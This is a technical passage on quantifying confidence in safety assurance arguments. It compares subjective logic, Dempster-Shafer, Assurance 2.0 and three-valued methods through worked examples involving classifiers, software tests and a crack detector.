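The 2026 example uses the same pair of opinions for every step that links a claim to its support. If the premise is true, the opinion about the conclusion is (0.95, 0, 0.05). If the premise is false, that opinion is (0, 1, 0), which means the conclusion is certainly false.

The step from Sn2 to G6 is easy to check by hand. In one of the paper's runs, the opinion about Sn2 is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which gives G6:

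belief = 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76

disbelief = 0.1 × 1 = 0.10

uncertainty = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.14

Belief falls by 0.04 between the evidence and the claim, and uncertainty rises by the same amount, because doubting the step between them is not a reason to think that G6 is false. The disbelief of 0.10 comes entirely from disbelief in the evidence.

That transfer of disbelief deserves more scrutiny than the lost 0.04. Herd and colleagues describe (0, 1, 0) as a conservative choice that treats the premise as necessary for the conclusion. Suppose G6 is the claim that the emergency brake works. The choice is right if disbelief in Sn2 means that the brake failed its test. But if it means that the test report may be invalid, the brake may still work, and the doubt is an undercutting defeater. The second opinion should then be (0, 0, 1), and probabilistic argumentation would give G6 an opinion of (0.76,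 0, 0.24). Support is 0.76 either way, but non-defeat rises from 0.90 to 1. An assessor who always enters (0, 1, 0) as a precaution will therefore report evidence against G6 even when nobody has found any.

### The three runs

Herd and colleagues run the argument with no evidence, with full confidence in all three pieces of evidence, and with mixed evidence. In the mixed run, the opinions are (0.9, 0, 0.1) for Sn1, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for Sn2 and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for Sn3.

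| Claim | Supported by | No evidence | Full confidence | Mixed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G4 | Sn1 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.86, 0, 0.14) |
| G5 | Nothing | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| G2 | G4 and G5, fused | (0, 0, 1) | (0.91, 0, 0.09) | (0.82, 0, 0.18) |
| G6 | Sn2 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) |
| G7 | Sn3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) |
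| G3 | G6 or G7 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) |
| G1 | G2 and G3, both needed | (0, 0, 1) | (0.86, 0, 0.14) | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) |

Without evidence, the top claim has a support of 0 and a non-defeat of 1, as it should. With mixed evidence, its support is 0.74 and its non-defeat is 0.95.

In the run with full confidence, belief in the top claim reaches only 0.86 because each step loses some belief. G2 and G3 both fall short of full belief, G1 needs both, and the last step multiplies the belief in the pair by 0.95. The opinions about the steps therefore matter as much as the evidence. If the belief in each step were 0.90 instead of 0.95, perfect evidence would give the top claim about 0.73, slightly less than the mixed evidence gives it now. The 0.95 is illustrative, and a real assessor would often have little to base it on.

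Fusing an opinion with G5's (0, 0, 1) leaves it unchanged, so G2 gets the same result as it would without G5. That is reasonable for a second reason to believe something already supported, but a reader who sees only the top-level result would not know that part of the argument has no evidence.

The mixed run also shows that a weak alternative can help. G7 has a disbelief of 0.30, but including it raises the belief in G3 from 0.72 to 0.85. This improvement depends on the two measures being independent. If both rely on the same sensor, one fault could disable them together.

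### How base rates add support

A plain product would give the top claim less than 0.86. In the run with full confidence, the unrounded beliefs in G2 and G3 are 0.9025 and 0.948, and 0.9025 × 0.948 × 0.95 = 0.81. The other 0.05 comes from the way subjective logic multiplies opinions. *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) sets out the general formula, which assumes that the two claims are independent. With base rates of 0.5, the belief that both are true is:

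b = b₁ × b₂ + (b₁ × u₂ + u₁ × b₂) / 3

The second term turns some uncertainty into belief to keep the expected probabilities consistent. Two unexamined claims with base rates of 0.5 have a joint base rate of 0.25. If someone proves the first claim, the probability that both are true should rise to 0.5. An opinion of (0, 0, 1) would leave it at 0.25. The formula instead assigns a belief of 1/3 and an uncertainty of 2/3, which gives 1/3 + 0.25 × 2/3 = 0.5.

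This is a valid way to combine probabilities, but the resulting belief is no longer a degree of support. The evidence in that example does not support the second claim at all, so it cannot establish that both claims are true, and the support for both being true should be 0. The difference grows in larger arguments. In the earlier example of ten necessary subclaims, nine with a support of 0.95 and one unexamined, the top claim's support was 0. If the nine have opinions of (0.95, 0, 0.05), subjective logic gives the top claim a belief of about 0.40. A regulator who sets a threshold on belief should therefore also require a minimum for each necessary subclaim.

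### Two treatments of a design assumption

All three results for the top claim assume that A1 is true. An assessor can keep this assumption and report that, given A1, the opinion on the top claim is (0.74, 0.05, 0.21). Any higher claim that relies on G1 is then also conditional on A1. Alternatively, the assessor can include the doubt about A1 in the opinion on the top claim. This takes another conditional deduction with A1 as the premise, which requires an opinion about A1 and an opinion about the top claim if A1 is false.

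Suppose A1 states that the operating conditions match the design conditions, and the assessor gives it a probability of 0.8, as in the earlier example of a passed test. Folding it into the mixed run gives:

| If A1 is false | Support for G1 | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Non-defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 is false | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| The evidence settles nothing | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.96 |

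The second row usually better describes a car that leaves its design conditions, since the car may or may not cope. Herd and colleagues recommend high disbelief when there are few data on what happens if the assumption fails, which gives a result closer to the first row. This leaves support unchanged, but it again counts missing evidence as evidence of danger.

The paper on the traffic-sign classifier takes a better approach by making the system's behaviour outside its design conditions a separate claim. Herd and colleagues' "resilience claim" is that the car detects that an assumption has failed and deactivates the function. The developers can then look for evidence for this claim. In the worked example, the assumption is that the camera operates correctly, within its specified range and in the specified weather. An expert judges this "very likely true with high confidence", which a conversion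 scale turns into (0.874, 0.051, 0.075). If the assumption holds, the classifier's test gives (0.977, 0.020, 0.004). Nobody has examined the resilience claim, so it has (0, 0, 1). The result for the top claim is (0.89, 0.018, 0.092).

Base rates add support here too. The test establishes the top claim only if the assumption holds, so the support should be 0.874 × 0.977 = 0.854. The operation gives the uncommitted 0.075 an even chance of being true and counts almost half of it as belief. The paper also lists an expected probability of 0.98 for the top claim, which is too high. The law of total probability gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 = 0.94.

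Keeping a claim conditional on its assumptions is safer while the argument is still branching. Suppose an assumption has a probability of 0.8, and two subclaims are both true if it holds and false if it doesn't. An assessor who folds the assumption into each subclaim and then combines them as independent gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 when the top claim needs both, and 0.96 when either is enough. The right answer is 0.8 in both cases. The 0.96 is the more dangerous error because the assessor has counted a single point of failure as a backup. Herd and colleagues mark an assumption as consumed once they have folded it in, so that nobody applies it again higher up. When branches share an assumption, the assessor must also wait until they have joined before folding it in.

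### An assumption known to be false

To show how A1 affects the result, Herd and colleagues vary the opinion about it. They use full belief (1, 0, 0), partial belief (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and (0, 1, 0), which they label "full uncertainty". The label is wrong because (0, 1, 0) is total disbelief, a term they also use when describing the case. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) states that a disbelief of 1 is equivalent to logical falsehood, and that an opinion is vacuous, or fully uncertain, when belief and disbelief are both 0.

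Notation may have contributed to the slip. For variables with more than two values, subjective logic lists all the beliefs together, then the uncertainty, then the base rates. *CUBICS* (2026), which estimates the performance of safety-relevant machine-learning components, uses this form and writes a vacuous opinion as (0, 1, a), where the 1 is the uncertainty. In the three-part form for a true-or-false claim, a 1 in second position is disbelief.

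The difference matters a great deal for the top claim. Take the run with full confidence in the evidence, and suppose that the claim is false whenever A1 is false:

| Opinion about A1 | Opinion about G1 | Support | Non-defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), nobody has checked | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0), known to be false | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the developers should find out whether the assumption holds. In the second, they already know that it doesn't, so they need to change the system or narrow the claim.

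The mislabelling also affects the paper's conclusion that lower confidence in A1 makes the opinion about the top claim less committed and less precise. This is true when the assessor becomes less certain about A1. But if the assessor becomes sure that A1 is false, and a false A1 makes the top claim false, the opinion becomes completely committed and completely precise.

### Dempster-Shafer models of the same problem

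Earlier work at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory in Toulouse, used Dempster-Shafer theory to address the propagation of confidence. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, defined confidence with belief functions but propagated it with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Wang, Guiochet and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory*, used belief functions for both. They derived rules for claims with one, two or any number of supports, and tested how sensitive the results were to the inputs. One reason a single rule is not enough, given in LAAS-CNRS's *Safety arguments and confidence quantification*, is that several premises for a statement may complement each other or be redundant.

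These models separate doubt about a premise from doubt about the rule linking it to the conclusion. In *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024) make the rule explicit by writing it as a logical expression with its own mass, so a reviewer who disagrees with the result can ask which expression is wrong. The step from Sn2 to G6 would need two expressions, "if Sn2, then G6" with a mass of 0.95 and "if not Sn2, then not G6" with a mass of 1. Multiplying by the masses for Sn2 gives the same (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) as conditional deduction. *Uncertainty Elicitation and Propagation in GSN Models of Assurance Cases* argues that a propagation formula needs this logical basis to justify it, and that few earlier models had one.

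For a claim with several premises, Idmessaoud and colleagues assess what each premise shows alone as well as what they all show together. Suppose a detector has a daytime test and a night-time test, each sound with a probability of 0.8. Either test alone establishes the claim with a probability of 0.3, and the two together do so with a probability of 0.9. (These figures are invented, and all the doubts are independent.) If both tests are sound, any of the three rules can establish the claim:

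both tests sound: 0.64 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.609

exactly one test sound: 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.096

The support is 0.70. With only the rule for the two tests together, it would be 0.64 × 0.9 = 0.58. The semantics of Herd and colleagues has one rule for the combination and does not represent what each test shows alone.

The other practical difference is that such a calculation needs no base rates. An unexamined premise has a support of 0, and so does any claim that needs it. This is a good reason for an assessor who wants degrees of support to prefer the Dempster-Shafer models, although subjective logic is more convenient when much of the evidence consists of counts.

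Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning*, apply the approach before there is a product to test. At that stage, developers have only a template for the assurance case, with a choice of techniques for making a machine-learning model robust. Assessing the template's uncertainty can help them decide which to use.

### Two metrics from one dataset

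Multiplication, the either-is-enough operation and cumulative fusion all assume that the opinions are independent. Herd and colleagues define opinions as independent when the information behind them does not overlap. Opinions based on two metrics calculated on the same dataset are therefore not independent.

The traffic-sign classifier recognised 500 of 510 construction signs. Suppose the developers also calculate a second metric on the same 510 images, such as the share of signs that the classifier recognises with a confidence score at or above a set threshold, and again get 500 successes and 10 failures. If they treat the two metrics as independent sources, cumulative fusion adds the results to give 1,000 successes and 20 failures. The uncertainty halves, and the lower end of the 95 percent range for the recognition rate rises from 0.964 to 0.970. A regulator who required the lower end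 to be at least 0.965 would now approve the classifier, even though the developers tested it on no additional signs.

Double counting does more harm when the shared dataset is in doubt. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the images represent the road, and each metric would establish the claim if they do. Each metric alone then gives (0.8, 0, 0.2).

| Method of combining the two metrics | Support for the claim |
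|---|---|
| Doubt about the dataset counted once | 0.80 |
| Averaging fusion | 0.80 |
| Cumulative fusion | 0.89 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.96 |

With five metrics instead of two, cumulative fusion gives 0.95 and Dempster's rule gives more than 0.999. The developers could reach almost any target by calculating more metrics on images that may not represent the road.

One remedy is to use a rule that leaves an opinion unchanged when combining it with itself. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) introduced one, the cautious rule, for sources that are reliable but may overlap. Averaging fusion has the same property, but it gives weight to sources that provide no evidence. Averaging (0.8, 0, 0.2) with (0, 0, 1) lowers belief to 0.67, so adding a metric that provides no evidence weakens the case. Both rules can discard real information, because two metrics on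 one dataset may detect different faults.

It is better to state the shared doubt as an assumption, "the images represent the road", combine the two metrics conditional on it, and then account for doubt about the assumption once. This gives 0.8 and still lets the developers count whatever the second metric adds. Herd and colleagues call representing shared sources an important next step. Their definition of independence may still miss some cases. For example, two teams could record datasets that don't overlap, but if both record only in summer, their tests would share a weakness because neither covers winter.

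### The number of judgements

The example has three pieces of evidence and six steps of support. Each step needs two conditional opinions, and including the assumption needs two more, for a total of fourteen. Each opinion contains two freely chosen numbers and a base rate. Herd and colleagues avoided most of this work by giving all six steps the same pair of opinions, but a real assessor could rarely justify that. A case with 200 steps would need 400 conditional opinions.

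Where developers have data, they can count how often the conclusion held when the premise did, and use the count formulas. This is seldom possible for steps such as "the developers have mitigated every hazard on the list, so the system is safe". For these steps, Herd and colleagues suggest asking experts to choose from calibrated verbal categories, and they call for structured procedures to collect the answers. They also cite a study of practitioners whose main concern about quantitative methods was the extra effort, combined with too little guidance.

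Diemert describes another method, based on Bayesian networks, in which the assessor decides whether a claim needs all its subclaims or any one of them, and gives each subclaim a number for its influence. The assessor also gives one number for the chance that the subclaims do not fully determine the claim. A step with four subclaims therefore needs five numbers, whereas a full table of conditional probabilities would have sixteen rows. Herd and colleagues need only two opinions for a step with any number of subclaims, because they combine the subclaims first. As a result, the assessor cannot record that one subclaim matters more than the others.

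## Software judged by testing and static analysis

An assessor can avoid many judgements by giving each claim a single probability. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that for a case with about 350 nodes, the Dempster-Shafer method of Idmessaoud and colleagues would take 26 hours and a Bayesian network with one probability per claim would take 14. They assumed that each judgement about a piece of evidence takes five minutes, and the Dempster-Shafer method needs two per piece while the network needs one. They also assumed 30 seconds for every other decision and default settings for four steps out of five, so the hours are rough estimates.

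Assurance 2.0 also gives each claim one probability, but only after reviewers have checked the argument and dealt with every known defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby replaced its rules for calculating that probability in December 2025. In their main example, developers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, such as disabled debugging routines. A fault could make such code run, with unpredictable results. The developers derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the program they exercise, because code that no test reaches may serve no requirement. They also use static analysis, in which a tool examines the program without running it.

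### Logic and defeaters before numbers

Reviewers first check the logic of each step, where the subclaims must entail the parent claim, not merely make it likely. If the subclaims entail it only under extra conditions, the developers state these in a side claim. For example, if the developers argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with every hazard on a list, the side claim is that the list is complete. A side claim is an assumption attached to one step, although it can have its own evidence.

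The reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. An open defeater makes the claim it targets unsupported. If the defeater proves true, the claim normally stays unsupported, because a reason to doubt a claim need not show that it is false. A true defeater makes the claim false only if it is "exact", meaning that it states the claim's negation. A false subclaim makes its parent unsupported rather than false, because a claim can be true even when an argument for it fails.

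On the two-number scale, an "unsupported" claim has a support of 0 and a non-defeat of 1, while a "false" claim has 0 for both. Assurance 2.0 therefore separates missing evidence from contrary evidence, but only during the review. When assessors later assign probabilities, every remaining claim counts as true, and a single number could not preserve the distinction anyway.

With subjective logic, Herd and colleagues can enter a possible leak of test data as an opinion before anyone has resolved it, and carry the resulting disbelief or uncertainty up to the top claim. In Assurance 2.0, the developers must find out whether the leak happened, repeat the test, or show that the risk is negligible. They can accept many small doubts as negligible risks, such as questions that a static analyser may leave undecided and people then have to review by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten such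 questions might be acceptable but a hundred would not. Assessors can then leave the accepted doubts out of the calculation, or give each one a probability of having no effect.

Resolving defeaters first ensures that a broken argument in one part of a case is not overlooked because of strong numbers in another. This is the core of Bloomfield and Rushby's reply to the critics Graydon and Holloway. However, a case with an open defeater gets no final number, so a manager who must decide before the investigation ends learns only that the top claim is unsupported.

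### From a test result to a probability

Evidence enters the argument in two steps. The first is a measured claim about what the developers observed, such as "the tests achieved the required coverage", and it should be almost certain. The second is a useful claim about what the observation means, in this case "the program contains no unreachable code". Most of the doubt is about whether the useful claim follows from the measured one.

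To decide whether the evidence is strong enough to use, an assessor can apply a measure that the statistician I. J. Good developed from his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. If E is the measured claim and C the useful claim:

Good's measure = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not-C)]

The result is zero for evidence that is equally likely either way, and negative if the evidence favours not-C. Another measure, from John Maynard Keynes, compares the claim's probability before and after the evidence:

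Keynes's measure = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Bloomfield and Rushby note that such measures can rank evidence differently. The next table shows a case of this, with logarithms to base 10.

| Effect of the evidence on the probability of C | Keynes's measure | Good's measure |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| From 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

For safety work, Good's ranking seems better. The evidence in the second row cuts the doubt by a factor of ten, compared with five in the first, but Keynes's measure gives it a low score because the probability was already high. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several measures, since each makes the assessor consider a different question. They think informal answers are often sufficient.

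The same reasoning favours varied evidence. If E₁ is a successful series of tests and E₂ is a second piece of evidence, then:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

More tests of the same kind are already expected to succeed, so both probabilities on the right are near 1 and their success adds little support for the claim. A clean result from static analysis adds more if that result was uncertain even after the tests but would be expected if the claim were true.

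Once the assessor accepts the evidence, the posterior probability P(C | E) becomes the confidence in the useful claim, which the assessor then multiplies by the confidence in any side claim. For the coverage tests, the side claim might be that the testers measured coverage on the executable code and not on the source code it was compiled from. The assessor would usually know whether this is true, so the factor would be 1 or 0, but other side claims are less certain.

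Bloomfield and Rushby handle higher steps in the same way. In one example, a subclaim has a confidence of 0.8 and its side claim 0.9, and the assessor reduces the result by a further factor of 0.95 because the inference itself is slightly doubtful:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684

The multiplication assumes that confidence in the subclaim does not depend on whether the side claim is true. If it does, the assessor should use the subclaim's probability given that the side claim holds.

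### The product and the sum of doubts

The harder problem is a claim with several subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, offered two rules. For subclaims with confidences c₁ to cₙ, the confidence in the parent is:

product: c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

sum of doubts: 1 − [(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − cₙ)], or 0 if this is negative

The product assumes that the subclaims are independent. The sum of doubts does not, because the probability that at least one subclaim is false never exceeds the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. This gives max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)), the Fréchet lower bound on the probability that all the subclaims are true. The true probability equals this bound when no two subclaims can be false together. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to add up risk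 limits for AI agents.

| Number of subclaims, each at 0.99 | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 256 | 0.08 | 0 |

Except for the row for fifty, the table follows an example from Bloomfield and Rushby in which every claim needs four others, through four levels of argument. Under both rules, the result depends only on the evidence and assumptions at the bottom, not on the shape of the argument above them. Deleting a branch therefore never lowers confidence in the top claim. If the developers are 95 percent confident in the tests and add static analysis at 90 percent, the product falls from 0.95 to 0.855, even though they now know more. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use.

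The low figures are sometimes correct, however. As with Pollock's hundred measurements, the product is right if the system is safe only when all fifty independent claims are true, but it should not be used for subclaims that back each other up. Bloomfield and Rushby still suggest both rules as a supplementary check for weak spots, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) says the sum of doubts may suit small arguments with high confidence throughout.

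### Four relations between subclaims

The 2025 rules start from what Bloomfield and Rushby call concerns, the scenarios in which the parent claim would be false. Each subclaim eliminates some concerns, and the choice of rule depends on how the eliminated concerns overlap. The table applies each rule to three subclaims with confidences (c) of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, where d is the doubt in a subclaim (1 − c) and w is its weight.

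| Relation | Confidence in the parent claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse: the subclaims eliminate concerns independently | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | 0.997 |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate part of the concerns | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃, with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.86 |
| Contained: one eliminates everything the others do | max(c₁, c₂, c₃) | 0.90 |
| Cumulative: each depends on those before it | c₁ × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2), here 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.76 |

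For the same three confidences, multiplying them gives 0.61, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives 0.55. An assessor who picks the wrong relation can make a weak case look nearly certain without changing any evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat testing and static analysis as diverse because the two methods work on different principles and may fail independently. With confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the confidence is 0.995. They then multiply this by the confidence in the side claim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. If that confidence is 0.9, the result falls to just under 0.90, which they take to show that diversity adds little when the side claim is doubtful.

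The combined figure is now lower than the 0.95 for testing alone, so the developers could raise it by deleting the static analysis. This happens because the multiplication counts the case in which the side claim is false as zero. If the only problem is that the methods overlap, the tests still justify 0.95, and including that case gives at least 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.99. Multiplying by the figure for the side claim makes sense only if its failure would leave both subclaims unsupported, for instance because the testers and analysts had examined the wrong program.

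Whether the diversity rule is correct also depends on whether 0.95 and 0.90 are degrees of support or posterior probabilities. If they are degrees of support, the rule matches Dempster's rule and 0.995 is correct for independent methods. But Bloomfield and Rushby take confidence in evidence to be a posterior probability, which includes the assessor's prior belief. Suppose the assessor was already 90 percent sure the program had no unreachable code. A posterior of 0.90 after static analysis alone then means the analysis contributed nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability given both results is 0.95, but the diversity rule gives 0.995 because it counts the prior belief twice.

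The more cautious containment rule keeps the confidence at 0.95, assuming static analysis finds only problems that the tests would also find. This is the Fréchet lower bound for a claim that either subclaim can establish. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for containment except when nobody can justify independence, but such cases must be common. In their example of two subclaims at 0.49 each, the diversity rule gives 0.74, but the true figure could be anything from 0.49, if the subclaims overlap completely, to 0.98, if they don't overlap at all.

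For partitioned subclaims, their example divides the risk into 60 percent from one hazard alone, 30 percent from another alone and 10 percent from all other cases, including both hazards together. The confidences are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80:

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905

A side claim at 0.99, that the three parts are separate and complete, reduces this to 0.896.

The weighted average, 0.905, can be the probability that the system copes with the next hazardous situation, if the three kinds arise in those proportions. That may be the right quantity for estimating risk. But a top claim that the system is safe against every listed hazard requires all three subclaims to be true. For that claim 0.905 is too high, since the system has only a 0.80 probability of coping with one of the situations.

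The cumulative rule is the chain rule of probability. With the figures in the table, one might be 0.9 sure that the test equipment records coverage correctly, 0.89 sure that the tests achieved full coverage if it does, and 0.95 sure that there is no unreachable code if both are true. When the confidences are conditional in this way, their product is exactly the probability that all three claims are true. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the rule with a safety case for a frontier AI model.

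### A Bayesian network for the tests

Some dependencies fit none of the four relations. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the claim is that a program is correct, and the evidence is that it passed its tests. The developers wrote the program from the same specification that the testers used to build the test oracle, which decides whether each test result is right. An error in the specification can therefore make both the program and the oracle wrong, and the faulty oracle may pass the faulty program.

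A Bayesian network can represent this shared cause. Bloomfield and Rushby give the specification a 99 percent probability of being correct. If it is, the program is correct with a probability of 99 percent and the oracle with 95 percent. If it is not, these fall to 50 and 2 percent. The probability of passing the tests depends on both the program and the oracle:

| | Correct oracle | Faulty oracle |
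|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 100% | 50% |
| Incorrect program | 5% | 30% |

They then consider a change to the procedure, in which testing may begin only if reviewers have high confidence that the specification is testable. This makes a correct oracle more likely. They report these results:

| | Original procedure | Testable specification required |
|---|---|---|
| An incorrect program passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
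| A correct program passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| The program is correct, given a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| The program is correct, given a failure | 59.21% | 36.33% |

The tests provide less support than the 99.49 percent might suggest, because the inputs already made the program 98.5 percent likely to be correct before anyone tested it. A pass is only about three times as probable for a correct program as for an incorrect one, which gives a weight of 0.47 on Good's measure (base 10). With the stricter procedure, the ratio rises to about 7.5 and the weight to 0.87. An assessor who looked only at the posterior probability would see it rise from 99.49 to 99.85 percent and might not think the extra review worthwhile.

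The figures in the first row do not follow from the probabilities given in the example. Those probabilities give about 14 percent for the original procedure and 8 percent for the stricter one, so the review still roughly halves the chance of accepting a bad program. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the inputs as "plucked from the air" and value the exercise mainly because it makes people think about how the parts depend on one another.

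For comparison, they also assess the original argument without a network. They average the confidences in the tests (0.97), the specification (0.99) and the oracle (0.92) to get 0.96, and acknowledge that this ignores the dependencies. The average is also too high, because the argument needs all three to hold and the probability of that is at most 0.92.

Nobody can generate such a network automatically from an argument's diagram, because the diagram does not show that the program and the oracle come from the same specification. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use the simple rules by default and keep networks for steps with complicated dependencies. Drawing the network, even without numbers, often shows whether a step needs one.

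### The doubt that remains

Bloomfield and Rushby define the doubt in a claim as one minus the confidence, and interpret it as the probability that the claim is false. On this reading, the claim with a confidence of 0.684 has a 0.316 probability of being false. But the step justifies only an upper bound of 0.316. The subclaim and the side claim together entail the parent claim, so the parent is at least as probable as the two together, and it may also be true when one of them is false. For example, if the testers measured coverage on the wrong version of the code, the program may still contain no unreachable code.

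A degree of support would involve the same multiplication but a different name for the remainder. For the passed test of the car's detector, an assessor using Assurance 2.0 would also get 0.72 but would label the uncommitted 0.28 as doubt. An assessor who prefers ordinary probability can avoid the problem by reporting "at least 0.72".

Even a correctly labelled lower bound does not show how much of the remainder counts against the claim. For example, a claim may state that two things are both true, with figures of 0.95 and 0.90 and no information about how they are related.

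| What the two figures are | Lowest value for the joint claim | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probabilities | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Degrees of support, with no evidence against either part | 0.85 | 1 |

The sum of doubts gives 0.85 in both rows. In the first, the probability that the claim is false is at least 0.10, and the two values differ only because nobody knows how the doubts are related. In the second, nobody has evidence that the claim is false. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses more careful terms for a related calculation. It finds the smallest confidence consistent with an assessor's partial beliefs and calls the remainder the greatest doubt.

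A single probability is still useful because it can be combined with operating experience. If a system runs for n hours without failing and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about even. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would take about 115,000 years to justify the failure rate required of critical airliner systems, which is one in a billion hours. But if the assessor was already 95 percent confident that the system had no critical faults, then after n hours without failure, another 10n hours without a critical failure are likely. That initial confidence has to come from the argument that the software is correct.

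The confidence can also go into an estimate of risk. If P is the confidence that the argument is correct, Bloomfield and Rushby write:

risk = P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk without the argument)

This treats the remaining doubt better because it does not assume that the system is unsafe whenever the argument fails. Suppose the risk of an accident is one in 10,000 if the argument is correct and one in 100 without it (both figures are invented). With the 0.995 for testing and static analysis, the overall risk is about one in 6,700. Multiplying by the probability of the doubtful side claim lowers the confidence to just under 0.90 and raises the overall risk to about one in 880. If P is a lower bound and the risk is higher without the argument, the result is an upper limit on the risk.

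Bloomfield and Rushby warned in 2024 that the absolute values produced by their earlier rules meant little, and recommended using the values only to compare arguments or decide where to focus effort. The warning matters most when confidence is high. In the risk estimate, lowering the confidence from 0.995 to 0.99 raises the risk from one in 6,700 to one in 5,000, and few assessors could justify choosing one of those confidences over the other.

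## A crack detector and a ventilator assessed without precise probabilities

If few assessors can justify choosing 0.995 over 0.99, one remedy is to stop asking them for such figures. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) instead sort claims into true, false and uncertain. They object to numbers because 0.9 looks the same whether an assessor derived it from a thousand tests or guessed it, and calculations further up the argument pass on the 0.9 without that information.

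### Strong knowledge and three values

The assessor starts with the claims at the bottom of the argument and calls a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong. Strong knowledge has to meet all four of these criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Direction | The evidence points one way, there is enough of it, it is representative, and somebody has looked for counter-evidence. |
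| Interpretation | The meaning of the evidence is not in dispute, and somebody has looked for biases and hidden assumptions. |
| Source | The source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or another trusted party has verified the evidence. |
| Method | The method is a recognised one, correctly applied, or independent experts have approved it. |

When the knowledge is weaker, the developers may still treat the claim as an assumption if they can enforce it, or detect when it fails and respond. They may also assume something outside their control if they can reasonably require somebody else to control it. Every other claim is uncertain.

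Each step of the argument has subclaims, A, and a justification, B, which is the reason why A settles the parent claim C. Assurance 2.0 calls B a side claim. The rule for the step is:

C has the same value as A if B is true; otherwise C is uncertain.

"Uncertain" corresponds to "unsupported" in Assurance 2.0, so an uncertain claim has a support of 0 and a non-defeat of 1. But unlike in Assurance 2.0, a false A makes C false whenever B is true. This is correct only if B also shows that C needs A, since a program can fail an unnecessarily strict test and still be safe enough.

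A defeater's effect then depends on its place in the argument. A true defeater among the subclaims can make C false, as a rebutting defeater should, while a true defeater of the justification makes C uncertain, as an undercutting defeater should. Hafver and colleagues suggest that the types of defeater in the literature may differ only in where they appear in the argument.

### Cracks in person and in photographs

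Their example is a machine-learning tool that uses photographs to look for cracks in a structure. The top claim is that the tool detects cracks as well as an expert inspecting the structure up close. The developers have compared the tool with experts, but both worked from the same photographs. The argument therefore needs the justification that experts do as well with the photographs as in person.

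| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| The tool's hit rate on the test images matches the experts' | True |
| The test images resemble those collected in real inspections | True (supposed for the example) |
| The images cover at least the areas planned for close-up inspection | Assumed, because the developers can check it |
| Experts might find more cracks in person than in images (a defeater) | Uncertain |

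Since nobody has resolved the defeater, the justification is uncertain, and under the rule the top claim is uncertain too. A better score on more photographs would not change this. The developers could ask experts to inspect the same surfaces both ways, or narrow the top claim to a comparison with experts who look at photographs.

The rule works less well if the defeater proves right. Under the rule, the justification would then be false and the top claim would remain uncertain. But if experts find clearly more cracks in person than on photographs, and the tool only matches them on photographs, then the tool misses cracks that an expert on site would find, so the top claim is false. The doubt is placed in the argument as an undercutting defeater, but combined with the test result it supports the claim's negation.

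### The probabilistic version

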